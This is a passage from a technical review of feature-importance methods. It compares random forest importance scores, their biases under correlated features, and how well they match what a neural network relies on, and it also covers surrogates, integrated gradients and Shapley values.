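Nembrini and colleagues instead give every feature a shuffled copy, which has the same values but no link to the outcome. The forest can split on the copies as well as the originals, and each copy's score is subtracted from the original's. In a million simulated data sets with unrelated features of 2 to 30 categories, the corrected scores were centred on zero for every feature. On the large genetic data set, the method took about 9 minutes. However, some splits use shuffled values, which can make the forest less accurate,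 so they advise growing a separate forest for the predictions.

Li and colleagues compared most of these scores. In their artificial data, only five of the 50 features mattered, all among the ten with the fewest distinct values. Their genomic test combined real measurements from fruit flies with simulated outcomes. The numbers below are the probability that a relevant feature scores higher than a useless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

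| Score | Artificial data, deep trees | Artificial data, shallow trees | Genomic data, deep trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Impurity recomputed on out-of-bag cases | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled copies | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased splitting (cforest) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Training and held-out shares multiplied | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
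| Prediction changes averaged over out-of-bag cases | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

In these classification results, permutation importance did poorly even though it uses held-out cases. This is probably because the signal was weak and the forests were inaccurate, so shuffling a relevant column could lower accuracy only a little. Li and colleagues developed the method in the last row and also chose the tests. Zhou and Hooker object that this method only reduces the bias, whereas theirs removes it, but the two never differ by more than 0.04 in this comparison. In Zhou and Hooker's own hard test, the shuffled copies did nearly as well as their method.

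### Correlated features

None of these fixes deals with overlapping features. If a table contains two identical columns, a forest will split sometimes on one and sometimes on the other, so each gets about half the importance. An important measurement recorded in five nearly identical columns could therefore rank below a weaker one recorded once.

It is also possible for a useless feature to outrank the real ones. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, give an example with five features and the outcome

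y = x₁ + x₂ + noise

The two real features, x₁ and x₂, have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and the three useless ones have a correlation of 0.8 with every other feature. On average over 1,000 simulated data sets, impurity importance was higher for the useless features than for the real ones, because a tree evaluates one feature at a time. With all variances equal to 1, a useless feature has a covariance of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 with x₁ + x₂, but x₁ has only 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. At the first split, each useless feature therefore predicts the outcome slightly better than either real one. If x₁ and x₂ also have a correlation of 0.8, the covariance for x₁ rises to 1.8 and the real features score highest.

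Correlation also distorts permutation importance, as the previous section showed. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated 12 features, the first four of which had correlations of 0.9 with one another. These four had weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0 in the outcome, and four uncorrelated features had weights of the same sizes. The correlated features, including the one with a weight of 0, scored much higher than their uncorrelated counterparts, both because trees tend to pick correlated features early and because ordinary shuffling creates unrealistic rows.

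Their remedy is a version of conditional permutation that uses the forest's own splits. For each tree, the program finds the features that correlate with the one being scored and collects the cutpoints where the tree splits on them. These cutpoints divide the data into cells, and the program shuffles the scored feature's values only within each cell. In the simulation, the correlated and uncorrelated features with a weight of 5 then scored about the same. The correlated features with weights of 2 and 0 were still overrated, though much less than before.

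Whether the higher scores are a fault depends on the goal. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* gives an example from genetics, where a group of correlated markers with high scores can help researchers locate the variant that matters, even if most of the markers have no effect themselves.

### Weighting the rows

Fröhlich and colleagues try to remove the correlation during training. Their method, local sample weighting or losaw, takes one feature at a time and gives more weight to rows where its value is unusual in view of the other features. The weight of a row is

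w = P(feature's value) / P(feature's value, given the other features)

For example, suppose 100 rows have two yes-or-no features that agree in 80 rows, 40 times on yes and 40 times on no, and disagree in 20 rows, ten each way. The outcome always equals the first feature. The second feature adds no information once the first is known, but the outcome is yes in 80% of the rows where the second feature is yes and in only 20% of the rows where it is no. Rows where the features agree get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and rows where they disagree get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Each of the four combinations now has a total weight of 25, so the second feature is no longer associated with the outcome, which is yes half the time either way.

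The drawback is that a few rows now have a large influence. By a standard formula, the weighted table has an effective sample size of only 64 equally weighted rows. A setting in losaw limits this loss but leaves some correlation in place. With real data, the program must also estimate the probabilities by predicting each feature from the others.

In a forest, losaw computes new weights for every candidate feature at every split. Fröhlich and colleagues tested it with 100 features, using a measure that equals 1 when every real feature ranks above every useless one. In the hardest pattern, two real features both correlated strongly with the same useless one. The ordinary forest averaged 0.417, the value when the useless feature ranks first and the real ones second and third. With 5,000 rows, losaw raised the average to 0.656 for continuous features and 0.999 for features with three values.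 With 500 rows, it raised the average to 0.547 for continuous features and made no difference for three-valued ones. When the real features were not correlated with the same useless feature, the ordinary forest's ranking was already nearly perfect. Losaw hardly changed accuracy on new data of the same kind.

The results for neural networks are much weaker. At each training step, losaw picks a feature at random, favouring those that currently affect the network's output most sensitively, and draws a batch of rows weighted to decorrelate that feature. The test used 1,000 features, 50,000 rows and a network with about 4 million weights. The final feature scores were also based on the output's sensitivity to each input. For two of the three outcomes, ordinary training already scored 0.999 or better on the ranking measure, leaving almost nothing to improve. For the third, which involved interactions,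 losaw raised the measure from 0.970 to 0.983. The network's accuracy improved slightly on that outcome and fell slightly on the other two. Fröhlich and colleagues did not tune the networks, which may explain part of these differences.

### What a corrected score describes

The repairs that average over out-of-bag cases or shuffle within cells score an existing forest without changing it, though shuffling within cells measures only what a feature adds to those it correlates with. Unbiased splitting, shuffled copies and losaw all grow a different forest. When that forest isn't used for prediction, as Nembrini and colleagues advise for theirs, its scores are useful mainly for what they reveal about the data. The simulations also test what scores reveal about the data, by checking whether a score recovers the features that the researchers built into the outcome.

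The two aims can conflict. In the hardest pattern with continuous features and 5,000 rows, the ordinary forest explained 89% of the variation in new data of the same kind, but only 45% when the features were independent of one another. This suggests that the forest did rely on the useless feature, so a high score for that feature accurately described the forest but not how the outcome arose. The losaw forest explained 67% of the variation when the features were independent. Its ranking described the data more accurately partly because it was a different forest, and that ranking would describe the original forest less accurately.

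## Why a forest's ranking need not match what a network uses

Even with all its biases corrected, a forest's ranking describes the forest or the data, and it can be wrong about a network trained on the same table. Models that predict equally well can rely on different features, and a forest and a network are likely to do so because different patterns are easy for them to learn. The program that computes the forest's ranking never runs the network, so it cannot correct for any difference between them. In some tables, though, the forest's ranking has to match what the network uses, and it is possible to say roughly which tables those are.

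### Equally accurate models

A table with 30 columns has 142,506 possible sets of five, and more than one of them probably predicts well. In 2001 Leo Breiman, the statistician who introduced random forests, pointed out that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher and colleagues point out that one analyst's model may rely on entirely different information from another's.

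Gene measurements are an extreme case. López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026), in *TabOmics*, predicted tumour types from the activity of between 12,042 and 20,531 genes. They measured accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that a case in a class scores higher for that class than a case outside it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A logistic regression reached 0.953 with all the genes and 0.945 with 500 genes picked at random. Two models could therefore use 500 genes each, with none in common, and be almost equally accurate.

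Fisher and colleagues turn this into a definition. They choose a class of models, a reference model f_ref and a small margin ε. The Rashomon set is every model f in the class that satisfies

e_orig(f) ≤ e_orig(f_ref) + ε

where e_orig is the ordinary expected loss, as before. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in that set. If even the lowest value is well above 1, every good model in the class needs the feature. If the range starts at 1, at least one good model can do without it.

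The range depends heavily on which models the analyst allows in the class, as the two identical sensor columns show. With f = x₁ as the reference and a margin of zero, the set contains every linear model whose two weights add up to 1. Reliance on x₁ ranges from 1 to 21 if the weights cannot be negative, but has no upper limit if they can. For example, the model 11x₁ − 10x₂ makes the same predictions as x₁ on every real row, and its reliance on x₁ is 2,421.

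Finding the ends of the range requires minimizing various weighted combinations of the ordinary loss and the switched loss over the whole class. Fisher and colleagues show how to do this for linear models, with or without a cap on the size of the weights, and for kernel models, which predict from a row's similarity to a set of reference rows. For those classes, the method is guaranteed to find the true minimum. There is no such guarantee for neural networks, even when minimizing the ordinary loss alone, so Fisher and colleagues left the range for networks as an open problem. Training many networks and recording the highest and lowest reliance shows that the range is at least that wide, but a network that nobody trained could lie outside it.

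### Reliance in a model nobody can inspect

Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Critics worry that such tools rely on race, sex or substitutes for them. The company that owns COMPAS does not publish the model, but the scores and criminal records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, are public. Fisher and colleagues looked for kernel models that could predict the COMPAS score from those records, and computed the most and the least that the accurate ones could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and any unmeasured substitutes for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score, though they may play a smaller role.

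The conclusion requires at least one accurate model in the class to rely on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, so that the range includes COMPAS's reliance, but COMPAS itself need not be a kernel model. This assumption is weaker than a guess at COMPAS's exact form, but outsiders cannot check it. If COMPAS uses answers that are missing from the public records, there may be no model of those records that uses race and sex in quite the same way.

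Even so, the models in the analysis learned to predict COMPAS scores rather than who reoffended, which gives the analysis a link to COMPAS that a separate forest would lack.

### Patterns that forests and networks learn easily

The Rashomon effect shows only that a forest and a network could rely on different features. The way each model learns gives a reason to expect that they will. A tree can cut a feature's range anywhere, and its prediction can jump at every cut, so 19 cuts can separate 20 narrow bands that alternate between positive and negative cases. An ordinary network starts as a fairly smooth function, and training makes small adjustments to all its weights, so it usually fits broad trends first and may never fit the narrow bands.

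Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) tested this in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* They smoothed the outcomes in the training data, which removes irregular patterns. The tree models became much less accurate and the networks hardly changed, which suggests that only the trees had been using those patterns. The researchers also rotated the data, so that each new column was a mixture of the old ones. The trees, which split on one column at a time, became less accurate, and the networks then outperformed them.

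In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues generated data in which any one of several features was enough to predict the class perfectly. One feature separated the classes at a single threshold, while on the others the classes alternated in several bands. Networks relied on the single-threshold feature alone. Shuffling it reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded features did not affect it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann and colleagues distinguished how predictive a feature is from how available it is, for instance how large it appears in an image. Non-linear networks tended to favour the more available feature even when it was less predictive.

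Whether forests or neural networks learn better depends on the pattern. *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023) compares them on several artificial data sets. In one, a case was positive if its first two features placed it on a ring. Once the table had more than 32 columns, every model except the forest was close to guessing, and the forest's scores still identified the two relevant columns among 2,048. In another, the answer depended on whether exactly one of two features was high, and the networks did better overall. LassoNet, a network that drops features during training, kept an AUROC above 0.9 with up to 512 columns. As in the example of the two switches, neither feature is informative alone, so a tree that evaluates one split at a time has no basis for starting with either.

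These results mostly concern networks trained from scratch on a single table. Newer networks such as TabPFN train in advance on a great many synthetic tables. Given a new table, they take the labelled rows as input and predict the labels of the rest without adjusting their weights. Their tendencies come partly from the synthetic tables, so the findings about smoothness may not apply to them.

Deep networks can now be clearly more accurate than random forests on tables with many columns and few rows. On 46 such tasks, López-García and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.943 for the best version of TabOmics, which is also pre-trained on synthetic tables, and 0.914 for a random forest with default settings. TabOmics did better on 45 of the tasks. *TabPFN-Wide* (Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of TabPFN adapted to wide tables beat a forest on a benchmark of 15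 such tables by a statistically significant margin. The older reason for trusting a forest's ranking was that the forest was probably the better model of the table, but that no longer holds on tables like these.

### A jagged feature and a smooth one

A made-up case shows how far a forest's ranking could be from what a network uses. A table has two features, both ranging from 0 to 1, and half the cases are positive. The first feature is jagged. Its range divides into 20 equal bands that alternate between mostly positive and mostly negative cases, and predicting from the band is right in 90% of cases. The second feature is smooth. Cases above 0.5 are mostly positive and cases below are mostly negative, and predicting from this split is right in 88% of cases. The two features' errors are independent.

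When the features disagree, the jagged one is right 55% of the time, so the most accurate rule is to always follow it. Suppose a forest with plenty of training rows learns this rule, and a network learns only the threshold on the smooth feature.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with the jagged feature shuffled | Accuracy with the smooth feature shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 90% | 50% | 90% |
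| Network | 88% | 88% | 50% |

Measured by error rate, the forest's reliance is 5 on the jagged feature and 1 on the smooth one, while the network's is 1 on the jagged feature and about 4.2 on the smooth one. The forest's ranking is correct for the forest and puts the better predictor first, but it is the reverse of the network's. An engineer who trusted this ranking and stopped maintaining the sensor for the smooth feature would make the network's predictions much worse.

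The forest's impurity importance could rank either feature first. At the top of a tree, one cut on the smooth feature lowers the Gini impurity by 0.29, while the best single cut on the jagged feature lowers it by less than 0.02. In a tree that splits on the smooth feature first and then separates the bands, the smooth feature gets an importance of 0.29 and the jagged one 0.09. In a tree that separates the bands first, the jagged feature gets 0.32 and the smooth one 0.06. A forest contains a mixture of such trees, so its ranking depends on how often each feature is available at the top.

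This example assumes that the network doesn't learn the bands. A larger network, longer training or a different encoding of the jagged feature might let it learn them, and its reliance on each feature would then be closer to the forest's. But the forest's ranking would be the same either way.

### Measured agreement

Few studies directly compare a forest's feature ranking with a network's, and their results conflict. The most useful ones score both models with the same method. If a study uses impurity importance for the forest and gradients for the network, the rankings could differ only because the methods do.

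*Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) compares a forest and a network that predict diamond prices. The forest, with 500 trees, explained 94% of the variation in the test data, and the network, with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, explained 93%. Despite the similar accuracy, two of the scoring methods gave different results for the two models. These were a conditional permutation score and SAGE (a Shapley-based measure of how much each feature reduces a model's loss). The results probably differed because a diamond's length and width are almost the same measurement, which seems to have affected the network more. Retraining ablation also detected fewer important features with the network, because the results varied from one training run to the next.

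The same kind of disagreement appears between networks and much simpler models. *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (2025) compares Shapley-based rankings for companies' environmental, social and governance ratings and reports generally low rank correlations between a network and a linear model.

In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) compared 16 kinds of model on a simulation of residential segregation. Simulated residents move house if too many of their neighbours differ from them. Five settings, such as population density and intolerance, control the simulation. The researchers trained the models on 50 combinations of settings, each run five times, to predict whether the residents would settle and how dispersed they would end up. They then computed Shapley-based local attributions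 for every model and grouped the models by how similarly they ranked the settings.

The models fell into two groups. One included the forest, TabPFN, a Gaussian process and some simple polynomial models, and the other included both ordinary neural networks. The forest's group put most weight on intolerance to predict whether the residents settled, and on density to predict how dispersed they were. The networks' group gave more weight to weaker effects, such as the size of the map. Model type doesn't fully explain the split, because gradient boosting also combines trees but was in the networks' group.

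The models also differed in accuracy. The typical error in predicting dispersion was 4.3 for TabPFN, 6.9 for the forest, and 9.9 and 10.9 for the two networks. Some of the disagreement may therefore be only because the networks had learned the simulation less well. Across all 16 models, pairs that made similar predictions also tended to have similar attributions (a correlation of about 0.85). That supports using a second model cautiously if someone has checked that its predictions match the network's case by case. Similar overall accuracy is a much weaker check, because two models can both be right 90% of the time but wrong about different cases.

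Feature rankings from a forest and a network sometimes agree. *A copula-based visualization technique for a neural network* (2020) derives feature scores from a network trained on only 150 cases and finds them consistent with a forest's. Both models were about 97% accurate. The paper treats the match as evidence that its method can find the importance of features in the network, but this assumes that the network relies on the same features as the forest. If it had relied on others, a method that correctly identified them would have failed the test, while one that only detected informative columns would have passed.

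A forest's ranking can also be a poor guide to which features matter in the data. In the simulations of *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models* (2017), where the relevant features interacted, the forest was worse at ranking the most important features correctly. The same weakness appeared in real hospital records, where the network's ranking gave better results when only the top feature was used.

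### Retraining the same network

A network can rank features differently each time it is trained, so a forest's ranking may have no single network ranking to match. In *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained the same network five times on the same images, changing only the random starting weights. They did this for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs, treated each pixel value as a feature, and scored the features with three common attribution methods. From each run they used the version with the lowest validation loss, as practitioners usually do. The importance scores from different runs were essentially uncorrelated for both data sets and all three methods.

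If five rankings are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of any other ranking's correlations with them add up to at most 1. So no single ranking, whether from a forest or another method, can have a correlation above 1/√5, or about 0.45, with all five.

Images probably exaggerate the problem because neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, so a network can switch between them without any difference that matters to a person. Gyawali and colleagues found that the scores varied most for features that had weak signals or correlated strongly with others. A table with a few distinct, informative columns should therefore give steadier scores.

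They also found that averaging the scores over all stages of training made separate runs agree more, considerably for the digits but only slightly for the photographs. The average is useful for finding relevant features, which is their main purpose. But it describes many versions of a network, and anyone who has to explain a decision needs to know about the version that made it.

### When good models must agree

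The case for a forest's ranking is strongest in tables with a dominant signal and features that are unrelated to each other. In such tables, every sufficiently accurate model has to rely on the same features, whatever its type. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, forests, networks and linear models ranked independent features in the same order.

The reason can be made exact for squared error. Let f* be the best possible predictor, and let f be a model whose expected loss is higher by ε. The predictions of f and f* then differ by ε in mean square. If the features are independent, scrambling one column produces rows with the same distribution as the real ones, so the two models remain just as close on the scrambled rows. It follows that

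√e_switch(f*) − √ε ≤ √e_switch(f) ≤ √e_switch(f*) + √ε

where e_switch is the loss with the feature scrambled. Take y = x₁ + noise with the same variances as before, but make x₂ an independent column instead of a copy. The best predictor is x₁, with a loss of 0.1, and scrambling x₁ raises this to 2.1. For any model with a loss of 0.11, the inequality puts the loss after scrambling x₁ between 1.82 and 2.40, an increase of at least 1.71. Scrambling x₂ can add at most 0.06. Every model that accurate ranks x₁ first, so the forest's ranking would be right about the network.

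The guarantee covers only features whose effects differ by a lot, because two features with nearly equal effects can swap ranks from one good model to another. The guarantee also requires the features to be independent. If they aren't, scrambling a feature's values creates unrealistic rows, on which accurate models can behave quite differently.

When features are correlated, a forest and a network can also agree because they share an error. In the simulation by Hooker and Mentch, forests and networks both ranked the strongly correlated pair too high. With weak correlations, larger tables removed the error.

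Another legitimate use of a forest is to choose columns before training the network. If someone uses the forest's ranking to delete 80 of 100 columns, the network can't use those 80, but it may still use some of the same information through the columns that remain. For example, a lender who deletes the applicant's age may keep the length of the credit history, which partly reflects age. The forest's ranking of the remaining 20 columns still need not match how much the network uses each one.

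None of these objections apply when the goal is to study the data. A researcher looking for genes worth testing in the laboratory wants to know which measurements carry information about the disease. A forest is a reasonable tool for that, although its importance scores have limits.

### Forests against TabPFN-Wide

Kolberg and colleagues found that a network, TabPFN-Wide, identified informative features about as well as a forest did, which seems to favour the forest as a guide to networks. TabPFN-Wide combines information from different columns using attention, a set of weights that it computes for each row. The researchers averaged the attention between each feature and the label over all rows and layers, and used the averages as importance scores. Their test tables had 50 cases and between 200 and 5,000 columns, of which three, five or seven were informative and the rest were noise. They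 compared the scores with the impurity importance of a forest with 200 trees by counting how many of the k informative features each method ranked in its top k.

López-García and colleagues repeated the design with up to 30,000 columns and a different measure, the probability that an informative feature scores higher than a noise feature. For the forest, this probability fell from 0.728 with 200 columns to 0.532 with 30,000, close to chance. For the attention scores from TabOmics, it stayed between 0.826 and 0.859, and the results for TabPFN-Wide's attention scores did not differ significantly from these at any number of columns.

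The forest probably looked equal on one measure and worse on the other because only the second distinguishes a near miss from a complete miss. The first counts the features in the top k. A tree trained on 50 cases makes only a few splits, so in a very wide table most columns never appear in the forest and score zero. An informative feature that the forest misses then ties with thousands of noise columns, whereas attention may still rank it fairly high, even if it falls outside the top k.

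Both tests compare each ranking with the columns that the researchers made informative, but neither compares the forest's ranking with what the network relies on. Parity between the forest and TabPFN-Wide therefore doesn't show that the forest's ranking explains what the network uses.

In the real gene data, very different lists were about equally useful. Logistic regression reached an average AUROC of 0.949 with the forest's top 50 genes, 0.955 with those from TabOmics and 0.956 with those from TabPFN-Wide. The breast cancer labels were originally defined by a set of 50 genes. TabOmics ranked about four or five of these in its top ten, and the forest only about two. The forest's list was also the least stable. When the researchers repeated the ranking on a different part of the same data, only about 25 of the forest's top 100 genes stayed on the list, compared with about 50 for TabOmics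 and 55 for TabPFN-Wide.

Even a correct list of informative features may not explain the predictions of the network it came from. With 30,000 columns, TabPFN-Wide's attention scores still ranked the informative features about as well as TabOmics's did. But the network was unable to turn the information in those features into useful predictions, and its average AUROC was 0.484, slightly worse than guessing.

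## Scores obtained by questioning the trained network

Surrogates and attributions, unlike a separate forest, are based on the network itself. Anyone who has the network can run it on any rows and record the outputs, and neither approach requires changing the network.

### Surrogates

To make a surrogate, an analyst runs the network on the table, replaces the known answers with the network's outputs, and trains a forest or a single tree on the result. The importance scores then come from the surrogate. Hall (2018) writes in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* that people reading a surrogate tree assume that the features near the top, and those that appear often, are the important ones in the original model.

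Training a forest on the network's outputs instead of the known answers can change the importance scores considerably. In the made-up table with a jagged feature and a smooth one, the forest trained on the known answers relied on the jagged feature, while the network used only the smooth one. A forest trained on the network's outputs would reproduce all of them with a single cut on the smooth feature. It would therefore give that feature nearly all the importance, which is correct for the network.

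The usual measure of how well a surrogate imitates the network is

R² = 1 − Σ(f − h)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

where f is the network's output for a row, h is the surrogate's output and f̄ is the network's average output. A perfect imitation scores 1, and a surrogate that always predicts the average scores 0. Hall recommends checking such a measure every time, because there are few theoretical guarantees that a surrogate tree represents the original model.

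Surrogates can also be local. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) generates artificial rows near one case, runs the model on them, and fits a small linear model to the outputs. Hall applied it to three predictions of a boosted-tree model trained on artificial data, and the linear models had R² values of 0.72, 0.57 and 0.40. In the worst-fitting of the three, a column of pure noise had the largest contribution. The fault could have been in LIME or in the boosted-tree model.

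### Perfect imitation with the wrong features

A high R² does not show that the surrogate uses the same features as the network. If the network computes f = x₁ on the table with two identical columns, the surrogate h = x₂ matches it on every real row. R² is then exactly 1, even though the network uses only x₁ and the surrogate uses only x₂.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, opposes explaining black boxes in high-stakes settings. Rudin expects it to perpetuate bad practices and possibly cause catastrophic harm, and wants models that are interpretable from the start. The limits of surrogate models give this position some support. A surrogate explains a row wrongly if its prediction differs from the network's, and even if the two agree on every row in the table, they may use different features. A surrogate that matched the network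 on every possible input could replace it.

The analyst can close part of the gap by also comparing the two models on rows unlike the usual data. This is possible because the network can label any row, even one with no known answer. If the analyst scrambles the two columns separately, x₁ and x₂ no longer match, and the R² of h = x₂ falls from 1 to −1. A surrogate trained on such rows would have to use x₁.

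For squared error, this gives a guarantee. Let δ be the mean squared difference between the network and the surrogate on rows where one feature has been scrambled. Then

|√e_switch(network) − √e_switch(surrogate)| ≤ √δ

where e_switch is the expected loss on those rows. Close imitation there forces the two models to have similar losses when the feature is scrambled, even if the features are correlated. But an analyst who has already run the network on the scrambled rows can compute the network's own reliance from them, without a surrogate. The surrogate is then useful mainly as a readable summary, for example a short flow chart of how features combine.

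Saves and colleagues needed surrogates because the simulation they wanted to explain was slow. They warn that choosing a surrogate by accuracy alone can lead people to base decisions on its quirks. For a hybrid-electric aircraft, a surrogate trained on 300 designs predicted the fuel mass of 700 others with an error of only 1.42%. It still produced rising and falling curves, probably artefacts, for some design variables that had almost no influence.

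Saves and colleagues therefore check the surrogates' feature rankings as well as their outputs. For each case, they compare two surrogates' rankings using a score that gives the most weight to the top of the list. The score divides the attribution in position j by log₂(j + 1), so the top feature has a weight of 1, the second 0.63 and the third 0.5. They put more trust in surrogates that agree on both predictions and rankings, because different kinds of model are unlikely to share the same artefact.

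Agreement between models is a reasonable filter for importance scores, but it doesn't prove them correct. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, forests and networks both overrated the same pair of correlated features. Saves and colleagues also say that most of their explanations of the segregation model probably describe the surrogates rather than the simulation. They couldn't check the explanations directly against the simulation because Shapley attributions need thousands of runs per case, and a single run took up to 30 minutes. A network for tabular data usually runs fast enough to be checked directly.

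### Integrated gradients

The simplest attribution method is to shuffle one input column at a time and measure how much the error rises. This gives a global ranking of the features and doesn't require access to the network's weights. Other methods keep the network frozen and fit a multiplier for each input, or score the features for one prediction at a time.

A natural local score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes slightly. It can be zero for a feature that has already had its full effect. Suppose a network's risk score is f = min(x, 1), so it rises with an applicant's debt x only until x reaches 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the debt is the only reason the score is high.

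*Integrated gradients* solves this by adding up gradients along a path. The method comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which defines the path as the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. The attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, software averages the gradient at perhaps 50 points on the line and multiplies the average by the change in the feature. In the debt example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score.

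When features interact, integrated gradients divides the credit between them. For f = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3) with the baseline (0, 0), the gradient for x₁ is 3α at a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input. This averages 1.5 along the path, so x₁ gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so x₂ gets 3 × 1 = 3. The scores add up to 6, the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, as completeness requires.

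The scores depend heavily on the baseline. With the baseline (0, 3), x₂ does not change along the path, so x₁ gets all 6. For images, people often use a black picture as the baseline. Tables have no such obvious baseline, but the average of each column is a common choice.

Integrated gradients also satisfies implementation invariance, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defines as depending only on the function that the model computes. Two networks with different weights therefore get the same attributions if their outputs match for every possible input. The condition does not cover networks that agree only on real rows. In the table with duplicate columns, f = x₁ and f = 2x₁ − x₂ have the same output at every point on the path from (0, 0) to (2, 2), where x₁ = x₂, but their gradients differ, so their attributions differ too.

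### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. For a prediction, the features are the players, and v(S) is the output one would expect knowing only the features in the set S. The features become known one at a time, and each gets credit for the change it causes:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S is the set of features that came before i. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a widely used family of methods for approximating these values.

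In the scheme of Covert and colleagues, a permutation test and SHAP can remove a feature in the same way. The permutation test then measures the loss over the whole table with that one feature missing, while SHAP measures a single prediction and averages over all sets of features that might already be known.

Analysts usually get a global ranking from SHAP by averaging the absolute values, which prevents attributions of 2 and −2 from cancelling out. This average can detect features that model reliance misses. For example, the average is about 0.4 for the random column x₃ in the badly trained model f = x₁ + 0.5x₃ if x₃ is normally distributed.

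The value of v(S) depends on how one fills in the unknown features, and two versions of SHAP do this differently. The marginal version, also called interventional, draws their values from the table, ignoring the known features. The conditional version, also called observational, draws values that are plausible given the known features.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* compares marginal and conditional Shapley values using the linear model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, for a row where all three features equal 1 and their averages are 0. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, which gives 1, 2 and 3.

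Suppose that the features are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and that x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.9. Someone who knows only that x₂ = 1 expects x₃ to be 0.9, and so expects an output of 2 + 2.7 = 4.7. Someone who knows only that x₃ = 1 expects 3 + 1.8 = 4.8, and someone who knows both expects 5. So x₂ adds 4.7 if it comes before x₃ and 0.2 if it comes after, for an average of 2.45. In the same way, x₃ gets 2.55. The conditional version therefore gives the two features almost equal scores, even though their weights are 2 and 3.

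Conditional Shapley values can credit a feature that the model never received. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* describes a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but its conditional Shapley values were not zero because it correlates with the inputs. The paper suggests that such values could help reveal whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its designers left out.

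Two further tests support the paper's claim that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. In a model of loan defaults, the researchers changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The test nearly guarantees this result, because the marginal Shapley value in a linear model is exactly the effect of that change. In the other test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response, and the researchers found more of the 40 with the conditional ranking. The model was a LASSO, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and the conditional values spread that gene's credit to the others.

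The marginal version is the better default for explaining a particular network. It gives no credit to inputs that cannot affect the output, although it may run the network on implausible rows. The conditional version is also harder to compute because it requires modeling how every set of features predicts the rest, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Janzing and colleagues recommend the marginal version for almost every use, while Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional one for risk management. The label "SHAP" can refer to either version, so a report should name the one it used.

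The marginal version is also closely linked to the credit-denial rules. A scorecard adds up points, so the marginal Shapley value of a factor is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average points for it. Apart from the sign, this is the shortfall that the official interpretation of Regulation B uses to choose the reasons for a denial. Marginal Shapley values therefore extend the scorecard calculation to networks, but a regulator might not accept them.

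### Small changes and distant baselines

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for any complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, it is unsafe to read an attribution as a prediction of what would happen if a feature changed a little, as people often do. A method is linear in this sense if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

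Single-feature models are enough to show the problem. In the table below, the input is x = 2 and the baseline is 0, so completeness requires the attribution to equal f(2) − f(0).

| Model | Attribution to x | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | Output rises |
| min(2x, 2) | 2 | No effect |
| 3x − x² | 2 | Output falls |
| x² − 2x | 0 | Output rises |

An attribution of 2 is compatible with all three effects, and an attribution of 0 doesn't mean that the model ignores x. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same thing happens generally when the model class is rich enough to contain many piecewise linear functions, as neural networks are, and the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. Someone who uses only the attribution to decide between two local behaviours then cannot be sure of doing better than guessing at random.

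"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival. The paper's theorem shows that this does not follow. For such questions, the paper recommends changing the feature and running the model many times. It also reports that the plain gradient is often more reliable than SHAP or integrated gradients.

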